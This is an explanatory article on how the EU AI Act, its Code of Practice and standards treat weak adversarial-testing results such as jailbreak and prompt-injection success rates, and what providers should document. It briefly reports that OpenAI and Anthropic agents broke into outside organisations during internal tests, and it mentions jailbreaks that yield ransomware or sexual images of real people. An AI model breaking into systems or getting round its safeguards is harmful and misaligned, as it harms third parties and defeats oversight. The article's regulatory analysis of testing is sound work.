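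Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that companies using the system can expect. A provider therefore can't withhold a weak result from those companies, at least if it changes what they can expect.

*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider with a score of 0.4 could truthfully answer yes, which would show that it had done the tests but not that its level of robustness was appropriate.

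Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. That act requires, where applicable, that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This rule is awkward for language models because every provider knows that some planted instructions will work, and nobody knows how to stop them all.

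### Article 55: models with systemic risk

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means, roughly, that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models have four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks
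- to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- to report serious incidents, and possible remedies, without undue delay
- to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The testing duty matters most for a weak result. The purpose of the tests is to find and reduce risks, so finding one isn't a failure to comply. Suppose the provider of the coding assistant learns from testing that its model will write working ransomware, and releases the model unchanged. The provider would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk. If it had blocked this behavior before release, the low first score would be evidence that its testing worked.

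Most prompt injections fall outside these duties because the harm they cause, such as an unwanted verse about ducks, isn't systemic. An injection that spread from mailbox to mailbox and stole data from millions of people might pose a systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes its provider, and so takes on these duties, only in exceptional cases. Article 55 may therefore require no one to retest a fine-tuned copy, even though further training can weaken its resistance to attacks, as it seems to have done with DeepSeek's distilled models. But if the company uses the copy to build a high-risk system, it is the provider of that system and Article 15 applies.

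### What the open-weight exemptions leave in place

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities. They must also give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits. Open-weight providers are exempt from both duties if the licence is free and open and they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and cooperate with the authorities.

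The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the provider of a very capable open-weight model has the same documentation duties as the provider of a closed model, and all the duties of Article 55. A high-risk system must meet Article 15 even if its provider releases it as open source.

The provider of a small open-weight model with no systemic risk would have no duty under Article 53 to document a score of 0.3 on an attack suite or warn anyone about it. Companies that build on the model would have to test it themselves or ask the provider. Those that use it in a high-risk system are in a stronger position, because the Act requires a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and help they need. The Act exempts free and open-source components from this requirement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

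### Does "cybersecurity protection" include jailbreaks?

The fourth duty in Article 55 could require a provider to protect the model against people who manipulate it with prompts. It could also be read more narrowly, as a duty to stop people from stealing the weights or breaking into the servers.

Nolte and colleagues argue for the broad reading in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They rely on recital 115, part of the Act's introductory text, which says cybersecurity protection should consider "circumvention of safety measures", and a jailbreak is such a circumvention. Article 15 also supports their reading, because it treats inputs designed to mislead a model as a cybersecurity matter, and "cybersecurity" should normally mean the same thing throughout the Act.

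The narrow reading has some support too. The duty mentions the model together with its "physical infrastructure", and most of the same recital is about leaks, theft, servers and access controls. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles don't contain. The first duty already covers adversarial testing, so the fourth isn't needed for that. Article 15 also names robustness and cybersecurity separately while Article 55 names only cybersecurity, but this gives the narrow reading less support than it seems to, because Article 15 puts attacks by third parties under cybersecurity.

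The broad reading seems better supported, mainly because the recital's wording is so direct. Even on that reading, not every successful jailbreak is a breach, because the recital is about systemic risks from malicious use or attacks, and the protection only has to be "adequate". Nolte and colleagues compare this word with "appropriate" in Article 15. The equally binding German version of the Act uses *angemessen* for both, so the difference in the English wording is a weak basis for argument.

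The choice matters most for open weights. Once anyone can download a model, its weights no longer need protection from theft, so the fourth duty would require little under the narrow reading. The broad reading would still require the provider to consider how easily people can get round the model's refusals.

### How the Code of Practice divides the problem

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for the Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter has separate commitments for two kinds of protection. "Security mitigations" protect against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. "Safety mitigations" include filters and refusal training, and they must be robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model.

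The narrow reading therefore doesn't excuse a provider that signs the Code from dealing with jailbreaks, because they come under another commitment. A signatory that ignored them would still fall short, however well it protected its weights.

The Code sets no maximum attack success rate either. Signatories decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, explain why, and assess the model against their own criteria. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it, and restrict or withhold the model where necessary. This approach suits a field in which one jailbreak that produces ransomware matters more than 48 trivial successes. But a provider can write criteria it knows it will meet, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has to examine the criteria as well as the result.

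Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the Omnibus it gives no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised European standard can give. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### The fine that didn't belong to the score

The maximum fine for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. High-risk systems have the same maximum. When Reuters reported the 2024 test scores, it mentioned fines of €35 million or 7%, which is the maximum for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

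| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 15, high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 15, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

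The maximum fine is normally €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a model provider with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million, not the €140 million one would expect based on the 2024 story. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, because 3% would be only €3 million. For high-risk systems, the maximum for small and mid-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts.

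The last row of the table is an exception, where a weak attack result could lead to the 7% fine. The Omnibus added a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

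An attack suite measures something very close to this. If simple rewording gets an image generator to undress a real person in 30 of 100 attempts, the outcome is reproducible, and the safeguards clearly don't prevent it reliably. The provider could still argue that the safeguards were adequate. According to the recitals, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so a comparison with rival products would be important evidence for either side. The provider must also correct misuse that people report, so ignoring a known jailbreak would be risky even if the original safeguards were good.

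Testers need legal advice before they test whether a model will produce child abuse material. Making such material is generally a crime, and the recitals mention red-teaming as a possible exception only where national law provides a defence.

### What the authorities have done so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

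The first formal step was much milder. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first letters to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Under the Act, model providers can still be fined for failing to comply with such a request or for giving false or misleading answers.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests came after the companies' agents had broken into outside organisations and the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

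These incidents involved agents that nobody had manipulated, so they are weak evidence of how the AI Office would treat a model that resists attacks poorly. But a provider that has to describe its external evaluations would also have to disclose a weak attack result. As of early December, no provider seems to have been fined or found in breach over such a result.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, describes one possible gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test.

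Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's FAQ indicates that the rules can apply to a model used only inside a company, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Neither the article nor the FAQ clearly covers a model that exists only in a laboratory. If the provider of the coding assistant found the ransomware problem and never released the model, Article 55 might not apply. If it released the model after finding the problem, it would have to document the earlier result as part of the model's testing history.

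The postponed high-risk rules exempt systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant design change, so a deployer shouldn't assume that an old recruitment tool will stay exempt.

The AI Office will also supervise most finished products whose provider developed the underlying model, while national authorities will supervise most of the others. Because the provider of the coding assistant built both the model and the product, it could have to give the AI Office access to the product and let officials inspect its premises in the EU. If it ignored a formal order for information about the product, it could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual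 turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be about €270,000 a day.

### Is there a pass mark?

No European standard seems to set a minimum score. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, have been working on a cybersecurity standard for AI to support Article 15. Once the Commission had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, providers that complied with it would be presumed to meet the Article 15 requirements it covers. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were late.

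ETSI, the third of these bodies, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. They cover a system from design to retirement and include security testing before release. They describe good practice but set no minimum number of attacks a model must resist. Following them also doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

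A single pass mark would be hard to justify. The US government's testers raised the attack success rate against a model from 11% to 81% on AgentDojo just by writing better attacks. A legal limit of, say, 20% would mean nothing unless the standard also fixed the attacks, the number of attempts and how success is judged, and providers would then train their models against those attacks. A standard for how to run and report tests would be more useful.

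Vanschoren (2025) similarly concludes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a simple numerical score doesn't give a complete picture of the risk. He wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. In his view, a safety benchmark, unlike a test of general ability, can directly demonstrate a harmful tendency. But it can't prove that a model is safe, because expert attackers may get round a fixed test and red-teamers may find weaknesses it missed.

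He also proposes that the Commission use bad results on safety tests to help decide whether a model has systemic risk. A provider could then come under Article 55 partly because its model did badly, even if other models were more capable.

Vanschoren's proposal would miss some of the less capable but dangerous models that he wants to catch. To save money, he would run the expensive safety tests mainly on models that had passed a threshold for general ability or were meant for sensitive uses. He would screen every model for manipulation and loss of control, which helps with those risks but would not identify a less capable model that readily writes malware.

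### Voluntary commitments in the United States

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included internal and external red-teaming of their new models in areas such as misuse and cybersecurity.

The voluntary commitment to external testing goes further than Article 55, which requires adversarial testing but doesn't say an outsider must do it. The Act's recitals allow internal or independent testing, and the Code expects signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases. The commitments are otherwise much weaker, because a company that breaks one faces no fine under it, while the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

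### What to document after a weak result

What counts as "appropriate" or "adequate" depends on what the provider knew and could have done, so the provider should record both at the time. The internal file should also include the facts that belong in a public report, such as the version, the safeguards and the number of attempts. The following points matter more to a regulator than to most readers.

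- **Which rules apply.** The provider should record whether the model has systemic risk, whether the product is high-risk, and why. A company that only fine-tuned the model should explain why it doesn't consider itself the model's provider.
- **How the result compares with its own criteria.** These should date from before the test. If the provider changes them afterwards, it should give the reason, because a limit that moves from 2% to 6% after a result of 5% will look like an excuse.
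- **What defences were available.** For the two severe failures of the coding assistant, the file could show which filters competitors use, which of them the provider tried, and what they did to harmless requests.
- **Who decided what, and when.** This includes failures that the provider accepted. "We accepted 48 minor failures because free tools give the same help" is a reason that a regulator can check.
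- **What happened in the retest.** The provider should keep the bad first result next to the better second one. The Act requires documentation of testing and results, and a file with only the second would be misleading.
- **Whom it told.** Companies that build on the model need to know its limits. A signatory of the Code should also update its report to the AI Office if the result seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable.

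The Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, so a weak test result is not one in itself. If a tester uses a jailbreak to produce ransomware and then deletes the ransomware, nobody has been harmed. If a customer uses the same jailbreak to shut down a hospital, the provider may have as little as two days to report it under the Code, because critical infrastructure has been disrupted. A provider that has already documented the jailbreak, its causes and possible repairs can meet that deadline much more easily.

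Keeping as few records as possible is a poor strategy where documentation is compulsory, because a missing record is itself a breach. Some companies may still prefer it, since fines for model providers depend on intent or negligence and records can be used to prove that they knew about a weakness. But providers don't have to publish everything they record, and the authorities must keep what they receive under Articles 53 and 55 confidential, including trade secrets. Providers can therefore document working attacks without revealing them to people who would use them.
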